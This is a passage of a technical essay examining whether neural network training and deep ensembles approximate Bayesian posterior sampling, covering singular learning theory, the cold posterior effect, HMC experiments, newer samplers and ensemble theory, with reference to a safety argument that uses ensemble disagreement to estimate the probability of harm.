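In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose think the strong claim that training samples from the posterior is probably false for real networks. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's share of the prior, even though SGD does not sample correctly within the region. This would be nearly enough for the sceptic if networks within one region generalise in similar ways. To support the weaker claim, they found that networks that had overfitted and generalised badly occupied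 smaller volumes. This result is consistent with the claim but does not measure how often training reaches each region. Measuring this by drawing networks at random is impractical for a language model, because the chance of drawing one that behaves like the small model Pythia 31M is, by their estimate, about one in 10^360,000,000.

The experimental question was still open in 2026. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the recent results as seemingly contradictory, since random sampling generalised poorly in one set of experiments while methods borrowed from molecular dynamics suggested the opposite. Direct attempts to sample the posterior raise a further difficulty for premise 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that averaging over the plain posterior gave worse predictions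 than SGD.

### Singular learning theory

The volume explanation has a mathematical basis in singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the parameters compute the same function. The theory measures how much room there is around a good solution. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

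V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a lower λ means that more weights are nearly as good as the best ones.

Consider a model with two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below 0.0001 form a small disc with an area of about 0.0003, and λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight does not affect the loss, so the weights below the same threshold form a strip with an area of 0.04, which is about 127 times larger, and λ = 1/2. The strip becomes even larger relative to the disc as the loss threshold ε shrinks. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that it is lower whenever the best solutions form a curve or surface instead of isolated points.

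For two regions of weight space, A and B, the theory gives the approximate posterior odds after n training examples:

log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

where L is the lowest average loss in each region. Suppose that λ is 50 in region A and 60 in region B. If both fit 10,000 examples equally well, the posterior favours A by about 10⁴⁰ to one. If B's average loss is lower by 0.01, B is favoured by about 2,700 to one, but with only 5,000 examples A would still win. The posterior therefore concentrates on regions with a low λ until there is enough data to justify a more complex solution.

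Both L and λ depend on the loss on the training distribution. If two rules agree on every input from that distribution, the theory predicts that the one with the lower λ will dominate, whether or not it is right about other inputs.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, but SGD may behave differently because it follows a path from its starting point. It can miss a large region that few paths lead to, and it normally stops long before it could explore the alternatives. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason in advance to expect such a method to prefer the regions the posterior favours.

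Noise could bring ordinary training closer to sampling from the posterior. The same paper analyses a noisy form of gradient descent and finds that, at small learning rates, noise pulls the weights towards more degenerate regions, where more directions leave the loss unchanged. But the analysis requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which SGD would sample a tempered posterior, which is the posterior raised to a power that makes it sharper or flatter. The steps and batches must be small, and the gradient noise must change only slowly as the weights move. Under these conditions, a higher learning rate makes the distribution flatter and a larger batch makes it sharper.

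Noise probably does not explain most of the agreement, though. Mingard and colleagues point out that gradient descent using all the data at every step, which removes this noise, generalises nearly as well as SGD when it can be made to converge.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, also try to account for the path training takes. They model SGD as something like a fluid seeping through porous rock, because networks' weights tend to slow down late in training more than ordinary random motion would predict. They derive a local steady state that is a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weights SGD can reach. The derivation assumes large batches and a λ that is roughly constant within the region. Because the result is local, it does not predict which region a training run will enter, and the region matters most for how the network generalises.

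*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to SGD is conjectural. *Math for AI safety* calls whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects "a central open question".

### How much of the premise survives

Premise 1 is a reasonable approximation on inputs like the training data when there are plenty of correctly labelled examples. SGD and the estimated posterior then favour the same small set of functions out of an astronomical number, which would be very unlikely if the architecture's prior were unimportant. The approximation is poor with very few examples or many wrong labels. Even with plenty of correctly labelled examples, ordinary choices such as the batch size can more than double the error rate, so describing a trained network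 as "one draw from the posterior" is too precise.

The premise that ordinary training samples from the posterior is mostly untested on unfamiliar inputs. Mingard and colleagues explain informally that SGD tracks the posterior when some functions have vastly more volume than others. Functions that fit the training data and disagree only on unusual inputs may have similar volumes, which would leave the optimiser more influence over the choice. This gives some reason to expect a weaker match on those inputs. The same counting method could test this with, for example, ten unusual images and two possible labels. That allows only 1,024 patterns, few enough to compare even if the networks disagree widely. Until someone makes that comparison, the agreement on ordinary test images is weak evidence that training and Bayesian inference would make the same mistakes out of distribution.

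## What direct sampling of the posterior has shown

The comparisons so far either estimated the posterior through infinitely wide networks or used a handful of training images. A more direct test is to sample the posterior of an ordinary network and see how well the samples' averaged predictions perform. Wenzel and colleagues did this for two networks in 2020 and found that the averages predicted worse than networks trained with SGD.

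### The cold posterior effect

One of the networks was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. To sample the posteriors, Wenzel and colleagues used a noisy variant of SGD. If its steps are small enough, it visits settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. They also sampled tempered versions of each posterior,

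p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower temperature gives a cold posterior. At T = 0.1, every training example counts as if it had appeared ten times, and at T = 0 only the MAP solutions remain.

On CIFAR-10, predictions improved greatly at temperatures below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 gave better results than SGD. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

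Cooling makes a solution's fit count for more relative to the volume of weight space around it. Suppose that region A of weight space has 100 times the volume of region B, but the posterior density is ten times higher in B. The plain posterior makes A ten times as probable as B. At T = 0.1, the ratio of the densities becomes 10¹⁰, so B is 100 million times as probable as A. If networks need such low temperatures, volume under the plain posterior cannot be the whole reason they generalise well.

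Wenzel and colleagues considered the sampling, the likelihood and the prior as possible causes. To test the sampling, they generated data from the prior of some very small networks, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average. Their sampler did best at T = 1 and agreed closely with HMC. Changing the batch size on the real tasks did not remove the effect.

They suspected the likelihood because standard training includes steps that have no place in Bayes' rule, such as data augmentation, in which the network sees randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. But the effect remained when they removed such steps from a modified ResNet, though they called the experiment slightly inconclusive.

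The evidence against the prior was stronger. When the researchers drew the weights of a ResNet-20 from a standard Gaussian, each network put most images into only a few classes. Changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the cold posterior effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. The researchers concluded that the prior was probably part of the problem.

### Sampling with 512 chips

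Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using HMC, a sampler that needs far more computation. They ran it on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. HMC gives the weights a random push, then follows their motion in many small steps, each of which requires the gradient over the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the new weights by a rule that corrects for the error from taking finite steps. The noisy version of SGD used small batches and skipped this correction.

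Short trajectories would produce nearly identical samples. For a weight prior with standard deviation α, Izmailov and colleagues chose a trajectory of length πα/2, which would give independent samples if the posterior were a round Gaussian as wide as the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps and about an hour. They ran three chains from different random starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs (passes through the training data), roughly 2,400 times as much as the 50-member deep ensemble they compared it with.

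They also changed the network to make the posterior well defined. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They did not use data augmentation.

With these changes, HMC samples from the plain posterior classified 89.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for SGD and 88.5% for the ensemble. The HMC figure appears to be for a single chain. HMC also had the best accuracy and gave the highest probability to the correct labels on the film reviews and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Its calibration was about as good as the ensemble's.

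The comparison put SGD at a disadvantage, however, because it excluded data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had trained a ResNet-20 to 92.2% accuracy using SGD with augmentation, which is higher than the HMC result. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the HMC study used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images and a slightly different network. But they suggest that a single network trained in the usual way, with augmentation, can beat the averaged predictions of a compute-intensive posterior sample obtained without it.

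The gain over SGD also came entirely from averaging. Izmailov and colleagues report that individual HMC samples were worse than networks trained with SGD because they fitted the training data less well. This is normal in high dimensions. If a posterior over d weights is Gaussian, the log density of a random draw is on average d/2 below the peak. With 100,000 weights the gap is 50,000, and cooling to T = 0.1 would reduce it to 5,000. Training moves towards the peak, so it can find a much better fit than a typical draw. A trained network is therefore not a typical draw from the posterior over weights, even if it often computes a similar function. This is evidence against the first premise of the sceptical argument, taken literally.

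### Why cooling helped

Izmailov and colleagues then used the code from the 2020 study to find out why the results differed. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using each of the two kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Data augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
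| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped by about four percentage points with augmentation and hurt without it, under every normalisation tested. The proposed explanation is that augmentation gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for. For example, if an image and its flipped and shifted copies together carry as much information as three separate images, counting them once makes the posterior too broad, and a temperature of about 1/3 would correct this. Wenzel and colleagues had already noted that one earlier team used T = 1/5 for roughly this reason.

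Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on this task at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' 2020 code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, whereas the 2020 paper had reported 81%. They point out that finite steps and small batches tend to make the noisy sampler's distribution broader than the true posterior, but Wenzel and colleagues had tested for such errors and found none large enough to matter. The HMC result is stronger evidence, because HMC uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects for the step size.

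So the effect is mostly not a failure of Bayes' rule. But the best of the eight results in the table came from a cold posterior with augmentation, and developers who want the best accuracy normally use augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues left combining augmentation with HMC to future work.

More recent work often treats tempering as a way to correct for a model that is wrong in some respect. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, reports on a seminar of specialists in November 2024. One speaker, Jeremias Knoblauch, pointed out that traditional Bayesian inference assumes a well-specified model, a prior that captures real beliefs, and feasible computation. Neural networks may violate all three assumptions, and Knoblauch presented tempering as one way to deal with a misspecified model. On this view, the best temperature is not always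 1, and there is no general rule for choosing it.

Unlimited training data can be another, simpler reason to temper the posterior. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, trained networks on synthetic datasets, which they could generate without limit. With unlimited data, the untempered posterior would collapse onto the best-fitting weights, leaving nothing to average, so they chose how much the data should count.

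### Different weight priors, similar results

Wenzel and colleagues had suspected that the Gaussian prior was a problem, so Izmailov and colleagues compared it on the film reviews with a logistic distribution, which makes large weights more probable, and a mixture of two Gaussians. Accuracy was 0.866 with the Gaussian, 0.869 with the logistic prior and 0.863 with the mixture. The Gaussian also worked well over a wide range of variances, as long as the variance was not too small. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the architecture affects the prior over functions much more than the weight prior does.

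This fits the earlier finding that widening the Gaussian does not change a perceptron's prior over functions. But all three priors were centred on zero and had similar variances, and the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews. A prior designed to favour different functions could therefore still make a difference. The experiment suggests that choosing another standard distribution for the weights is unlikely to produce such a prior.

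Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether the posterior average's confidence could be used to detect unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a more confident prediction than a random unfamiliar image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HMC scored 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers, while the deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detection method that doesn't use a posterior scored 0.882 and 0.991, so even HMC's larger gain over the ensemble, on house numbers, was small compared with that method's.

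### Did the chains reach the posterior?

All of these results assume that HMC ran for long enough. About four years later, Lucius Bushnaq disputed that assumption in a LessWrong post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Bushnaq accepts singular learning theory's volume explanation of generalisation, which implies that exact Bayesian inference should do at least as well as SGD. He read the paper as reporting the opposite and concluded that the sampler must have failed.

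The argument rests on a diagnostic called R̂, which compares the variance of the pooled samples from all the chains with the average variance within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range, and far above 1 if, for example, one chain keeps predicting a probability near 0.2 while another keeps predicting 0.8. For predictions on test data, Izmailov and colleagues found that R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. They also found that R̂ was small for most of the weights but very large for some, and wrote that the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions in weight space.

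Bushnaq objects that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so good mixing of the predictions is not enough. The chains might jump quickly between regions but spend too little time in the largest ones, overrepresenting small regions that generalise badly.

Bushnaq is right that the chains did not mix fully in weight space, but this can be harmless. Suppose a model predicts w₁w₂x and the data show that w₁w₂ is close to 6. The settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) compute the same function, but to move between them a chain would have to pass through settings that fit the data badly. One chain may stay among the positive settings and another among the negative ones, which gives a huge R̂ for w₁. Yet with a symmetric prior, either chain alone gives exactly the right predictions. Real networks have far more symmetries of this kind. Reordering the 16 units of a single layer gives about 21 trillion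 equivalent settings. At the 2024 seminar, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite discussed a conjecture that SGD may find only one minimum, apart from such reorderings. If that is true, and if it also holds for the posterior, a chain would not need to visit the other copies.

The mechanism Bushnaq proposes is also doubtful. HMC's acceptance rule ensures that a chain that moves freely among regions will, in the long run, spend time in each in proportion to its posterior probability, so frequent jumping would correct the balance between regions. The more realistic danger is that every chain missed some large region, or that each chain got stuck near where it started. R̂ cannot detect a region that every chain missed, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions could hold most of the posterior probability.

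Their other measurements suggest that the chains agreed well, but not perfectly. One chain's average prediction gave the same label as the average of the other two on 94% of CIFAR-10 test images, but on only 86% of images with artificial corruptions such as noise. Some disagreement would occur even with perfect samples, because each chain has a limited number of them. Still, the lower figure means that good mixing on ordinary test images does not guarantee good mixing on unfamiliar ones, where it would matter most for a safety argument.

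The paper reports that the HMC averages generalised better than SGD on ordinary test images and reviews, and worse only under distribution shift, on the corrupted images. Bushnaq's main reason for suspecting a failure, that the averages generalised worse than SGD, is therefore wrong for ordinary test data. The results there are what Bushnaq's theory predicts.

Worse predictions than SGD's would not prove that the sampling was wrong, because even exact posterior samples can give bad predictions when the prior is unsuitable. As Alexander Alemi noted in the talk that Fortuin and colleagues summarise, Bayesian predictions are optimal only on average and only if the model is well specified. The HMC samples are probably close enough to the posterior to support the results on ordinary test data, but they are weaker evidence about rare regions of weight space or behaviour on very unusual inputs.

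### Newer samplers

Since HMC takes too much compute for most networks, other researchers have looked for methods that need less. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, start from a deep ensemble and run a separate chain from each trained network. In each chain, the weights move at constant speed, the gradient turns their direction towards better solutions, and random noise also changes their direction. The method has no accept-or-reject test, so it relies on small steps to limit the error.

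On six small tabular datasets, the sampler was up to about nine times faster than an earlier method based on HMC. The networks were small, with at most about 106,000 weights. On pictures of clothing, a network with about 62,000 weights reached 92.5% accuracy with sampling, compared with 91.8% for the deep ensemble. On film reviews, accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, although the predicted probabilities improved more in one case.

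This method still needs the whole training set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to small batches. They proved that small-batch noise does no harm in the limit of tiny steps if it is equally strong in every direction. Real noise is much stronger in some directions than others and pulls the chain away from the posterior. Their sampler, pSMILE, rescales each weight by its estimated noise to reduce this bias. It also cancels any step with an unusually large numerical error. Without this safeguard, sampling failed completely.

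Sommer and colleagues tested pSMILE on an image network with 11.2 million weights and a vision transformer with 22 million. Accuracy rose from 90.0% with the deep ensemble to 91.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.9% to 77.3% with the transformer on another image dataset. An older sampler did as well on CIFAR-10. pSMILE also improved the predictions of a language model with 10.8 million weights. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, because their correction treats each weight separately, ignoring correlations in the noise. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) describes another sampler that tries to control this noise by estimating its variance.

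These gains show that exploring around trained networks can be useful, but they don't settle whether training favours the same functions as the posterior. Each chain starts at a network trained in the usual way and contributes the same number of samples. If one chain explores a region with 90% of the posterior probability and another explores a region with 10%, each still supplies half of the average. With many chains, the regions would be weighted correctly only if ordinary training reached each one about in proportion to its posterior probability, which is close to the claim in dispute. HMC from random starting points doesn't rely on this assumption, so it remains the better test despite its smaller network.

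In the most recent comparison, Hülskamp and colleagues also found that most of the benefit comes from ensembling. They studied transformers that read a whole table of examples and predict the missing labels. For models with about 1.5 to 9 million weights, a deep ensemble improved the average log probability of the correct answer by 1.7% to 3.1% over its average member. Running pSMILE from the ensemble's members added at most another 0.42%.

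Another of their experiments is relevant to Bengio's plan to train a network to estimate posterior probabilities directly. They generated tables whose labels came from small random networks, and trained a transformer to predict what a Bayesian would conclude from each table. Its answers were very close to those from long sampling runs. Most of the remaining error came from a small share of inputs, and the transformer did worse on table sizes that had been rare in training.

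### Networks of the size now deployed

HMC is infeasible for deployed language models, which can have thousands of times as many weights as the largest network in these experiments. Each CIFAR-10 sample required about 70,000 passes through the training data, while a language model may be trained on most of its data only once. If HMC needed as many passes for a language model, one sample would take about as much compute as 70,000 training runs.

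At the 2024 seminar, Laurence Aitchison argued that developers may not need Bayesian methods for this stage of training. If a network trains on each example only once, it predicts every example before learning from it, so memorising old examples does not help. Aitchison argued that the standard training objective is then equivalent to Bayesian model averaging. The argument does not apply when a network trains on the same examples many times. Aitchison thought Bayesian methods were easier to apply when developers adapt a trained model with a small dataset.

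Samplers that need less compute than HMC may soon run on much larger models, but researchers would have no HMC samples to check them against. Better test scores would not show that a sampler is accurate, since a method can predict well without being close to the posterior. For networks of this size, researchers do not know whether the plain posterior would predict better than ordinary training, what temperature would work best, or whether the posterior would favour the same rule as SGD when several rules fit the training data.

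## Whether an ensemble is a set of posterior samples

The sceptic's second premise is that an ensemble of N networks is roughly N draws from the posterior. This would follow if each training run were an exact posterior draw, but the evidence so far supports only a loose match. Accurate predictions from the ensemble are not enough to support the sceptic's argument, because the third premise uses the share of members that predict harm to estimate a posterior probability. An ensemble can predict accurately even when that share is a poor estimate.

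### A model in which the premise is exactly true

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Suppose that the weight prior is a standard Gaussian, so that each weight independently has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the labels contain no noise. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is

∇L(w) = Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

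The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can move w only in the directions that those inputs span. We can write w = u + v, where u lies in those directions and v is perpendicular to every training input. Because v·xᵢ = 0, the predictions on the training data depend only on u. With small enough steps, gradient descent takes u to u*, the one value that fits the labels, and leaves v at its initial value v₀, so training ends at u* + v₀.

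Bayes' rule gives the same result. The labels rule out every setting of the weights in which u differs from u*. Under a standard Gaussian prior, u and v are independent, so v keeps its prior distribution. A posterior draw is therefore u* plus a random v from the prior. If the developer draws the initial weights from the prior, v₀ is such a v, and N training runs give N independent posterior draws.

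The smallest case is a linear model with two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and output 1. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², and its gradient is (w₁ − 1, 0), so training never changes w₂. A run that starts at (a, b) ends at (1, b) and predicts 1 + b on the input (1, 1). Since b comes from a standard Gaussian, the predictions of a large ensemble have mean 1 and variance 1. The posterior also fixes w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ with mean 0 and variance 1, so its prediction has the same mean and variance.

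### What weight decay changes

If the loss also includes a slight weight decay, (λ/2)‖w‖², each training step of size η multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ, since the data don't affect w₂. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 37% of the initial w₂ remains after 10,000 steps and 0.005% after 100,000. The other weight, w₁, settles at 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.999. Every member eventually predicts about 1 on the input (1, 1), so the ensemble's variance there approaches zero, although the posterior's variance is still about 1.

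This happens because training with weight decay optimises for the MAP solution, and a linear model has only one, so every run converges to it. Whether the ensemble samples the posterior thus depends on details that barely affect the fit to the training data. The initialisation also matters, because without weight decay, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 would give the ensemble a variance of 0.01.

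An *anchored ensemble* avoids the collapse by pulling each member towards its own random starting point instead of towards zero. In the example, w₂ then stays at b, which preserves the variance on the new input. If the labels are noisy, anchoring alone leaves too little variance in w₁. With noise of variance σ² = 0.1, the posterior variance of w₁ is σ²/(1 + σ²), or about 0.091, but among anchored members it is only σ⁴/(1 + σ²)², or about 0.008, because they all fit the same noisy label. Adding a fresh random error of variance σ² to each member's copy of the label restores the correct variance and makes the members exact posterior draws again.

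Ordinary networks have many separate solutions, so the members of an ensemble still disagree somewhat even when trained with weight decay. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) defend ensembles for this reason in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, but accept that an ensemble is often a silly approximation to a posterior with only one peak.

### Very wide networks

The linear result carries over, with a complication, to networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, set out the theory, which needs two functions of a pair of inputs:

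- **The prior kernel κ(x, x′)** is the covariance between the network's outputs at x and x′ under random weights. It describes the network prior.
- **The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′)** measures how far a gradient step on x′ moves the output at x. In the infinite limit it stays fixed during training, so the network learns as a linear model does.

Take a single training example (x₁, y₁), and let f₀ be the network's function before training. Training without weight decay turns it into

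f(x) = f₀(x) + r [y₁ − f₀(x₁)], where r = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)

Over random initialisations, the prediction has mean r y₁ and variance κ(x, x) − 2r κ(x, x₁) + r² κ(x₁, x₁). The posterior under the network prior has the same formulas for its mean and variance, but with r = κ(x, x₁) / κ(x₁, x₁). The ensemble samples the posterior only if the two values of r are equal. Training only the last layer would make them equal, because that layer's part of Θ equals κ. The two values generally differ when all the layers are trained.

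He and others proposed a correction in 2020, which Zanger and colleagues adopt. It adds to each network a random function that supplies the part of Θ missing from κ, so that the kernel before training matches the kernel that governs training. With made-up values, κ = 1 and Θ = 2 for an input paired with itself, κ(x, x₁) = 0.5, Θ(x, x₁) = 0.6 and y₁ = 1, the predictions at x are:

| | Mean | Variance |
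|---|---|---|
| Posterior under the network prior | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.30 | 1.82 |

The corrected ensemble consists of exact posterior samples, but under a Gaussian process prior with kernel Θ rather than the network prior. The correction widens the spread and leaves the mean unchanged, so it does little to support the sceptic's premise as stated. Even an infinite plain ensemble of infinitely wide networks can differ from the posterior under the network prior in both its average prediction and its spread.

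Neither variance formula contains the label y₁, so in this limit an ensemble's disagreement depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. This explains why a method that takes much less compute can reproduce it. In random network distillation, a developer fixes one network at random weights and trains another to imitate its outputs on the training inputs. The imitation error on a new input measures its novelty. Zanger and colleagues proved that, at infinite width, half the squared error with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 ensemble members. With a specially built target, the errors become posterior samples, centred on zero, for the prior with kernel Θ.

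In their experiment with small networks and ten training points, the mismatch between the two methods shrank steadily as the layers got wider. But in this theory, an infinitely wide network never learns new features, and Zanger and colleagues call the relationship at finite width an open question.

### Why a larger ensemble does not converge

An ensemble of ordinary networks doesn't converge to the posterior as members are added. Each region of weight space is weighted by how often training reaches it rather than by its posterior probability, as happens with sampling chains that start from trained networks. Within each region, the members also gather at the lowest points of the loss instead of spreading out as posterior samples would.

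Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, made this precise by treating training as a search over probability distributions on the weights instead of over individual weight settings. This makes the problem convex, so a suitable method can find the global optimum. Later authors summarise the result as showing that an ensemble is Bayesian only if its members train jointly, with a term in the objective that encourages diversity. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, likewise conclude from earlier work that plain ensembles do not approach the posterior as they grow, because every member sits at a local peak. In their own 100-member ensembles for forecasting El Niño, performance levelled off at about 10 to 20 members. Such levelling off means only that further members resemble the earlier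 ones, not that the ensemble has converged to the posterior.

*Repulsive ensembles* add the missing diversity term. In one version, which Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, describe, each member moves through weight space in the direction

∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log q(w)

where q is the density of the ensemble's members. The first term pulls a member towards weights with a high posterior density, and the second pushes it away from crowded places. The two cancel everywhere when q equals the posterior. With weight decay in the two-weight example, the repulsion would keep w₂ from collapsing to zero.

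The guarantee holds only for a very large number of members, and pushing the weights of a few networks apart doesn't ensure that their predictions differ. Two networks can have the same hidden units in different orders, for example, and compute the same function. Pushing the outputs apart instead often makes the networks fit the data badly, since most training images have only one sensible label. Yashima and colleagues therefore push apart the features that the networks compute just before the final layer. For example, a network can recognise a male lion by its mane or its face, and an ensemble in which some members rely on the face is more likely to recognise a lioness, which has no mane. On standard image datasets, their method beat plain ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness.

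That improvement matters for the larger question because it comes from changing which rules the networks learn, but it is weak evidence for Bayesian inference. Wilson and Izmailov point out that Bayesian methods do not actively promote diversity. If nearly all of the posterior probability belongs to networks that rely on the mane, nearly all the networks in an accurate sample will rely on it too. Earlier repulsive methods stayed closer to the posterior over weights or functions, and Yashima and colleagues report that none had significantly improved on plain ensembles in accuracy and calibration. McAfee and Barnes suggest that networks may have so many local solutions that independent runs rarely find the same one, in which case repulsion would add little.

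### Approximating the average without sampling

Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles do not converge to the posterior, but argue that this objection would also disqualify most methods called Bayesian. For example, the Laplace approximation and variational inference with a Gaussian do not converge to it either, however many samples one draws.

They treat the Bayesian model average as an integral to estimate from a small number of points, usually 10 to 100. Random posterior draws are a poor choice with so few points because some will be nearly redundant. Points from different large regions of good solutions are a better choice, and repeated training roughly provides them. In a simple regression problem, they compared approximations with a reference made from 10 HMC chains of 500 samples each. Adding members to an ensemble, up to 50, brought its predictions much closer to the reference.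 Adding samples from a Gaussian variational approximation hardly helped, because they all came from one region and gave similar predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues found the same ordering on image classification. Deep ensembles' predictions were about as close to HMC's as those of a standard sampler based on noisy SGD, and closer than those of variational inference. All of these methods still gave predictions distinct from HMC's, though separate HMC chains did not agree perfectly with one another either.

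This is a good defence of ensembles as a way to approximate the average, but it doesn't fully support the sceptic's premise 3. If the members are well-chosen points rather than random draws, one alarm among 20 members means a posterior probability of about 5% only if each member represents an equal share of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov expect roughly equal shares, because SGD solutions have similar losses and the posterior should have a similar shape around each. But singular learning theory shows that regions with the same loss can differ enormously in volume, so similar losses don't guarantee equal shares.

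### A prior fitted to the data

A different argument makes ensembles exactly Bayesian by changing the prior. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, use a method that chooses the prior after seeing the data. It picks the prior π that gives the data the highest average likelihood:

p_π(D) = E_π[p(D | w)]

Suppose the weights have only three possible settings, A, B and C, which give the data likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The average likelihood under a uniform prior is about 0.77. The highest possible average is 0.9, which a prior achieves by giving C no probability. In general, if the method allows every prior, the best ones put all their probability on the settings with the highest likelihood.

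If a prior puts probability only on parameter settings that reach the maximum likelihood, those settings all explain the data equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. A deep ensemble whose N members all reach the maximum likelihood defines such a prior, with probability 1/N on each member. Its averaged prediction is therefore the exact Bayesian model average for that prior. This does not conflict with Wild and colleagues, because they hold the prior fixed.

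The proof is sound, but it has almost no bearing on inductive bias. In the example, an even split between A and B is optimal, and so is putting 99% or 100% on A. By the same reasoning, a single trained network performs exact Bayesian inference, with a prior that puts all its probability on that network. If A identifies birds by their shape and B by the water behind them, the argument gives no reason to favour either. The choice between them still comes from the architecture, the initialisation and SGD.

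Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal and that their result does not show which of these would represent uncertainty best. They also suggest that such priors may be too strong, since they make Bayesian inference trivial. For the sceptic, the result is a reason not to base an argument on whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. The dispute is about a prior that a developer fixes before seeing the data, and only such a prior can favour a safe rule over a dangerous one that fits equally well.

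### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

If plain ensembles miss the spread of the posterior around each solution, adding that spread should improve them. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using two sets of photographs, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. They then used several methods to replace each member with a distribution around it. One method, SWAG, continues SGD at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through. Another applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer only.

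For the photographs with 100 classes, the average log probability of the correct label (higher is better) was:

| Members | Plain ensemble | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.884 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 |

The Bayesian versions did better than plain training for a single network but worse for ensembles of five or more. Going from one plain network to an ensemble of 20 raised the score by 0.267, while the best Bayesian treatment of a single network raised it by 0.062. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, though a few Bayesian ensembles did slightly better on the molecular data.

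Drawing more samples from each distribution did not change the result. Narrowing the distributions nearly always helped, which suggests they were too wide for a large ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each Bayesian network to be well calibrated by itself, and averaging calibrated networks can make the predictions underconfident. On the 100-class photographs, the calibration error of the 20-member ensemble was 0.049 without the added distributions and 0.079 with SWAG.

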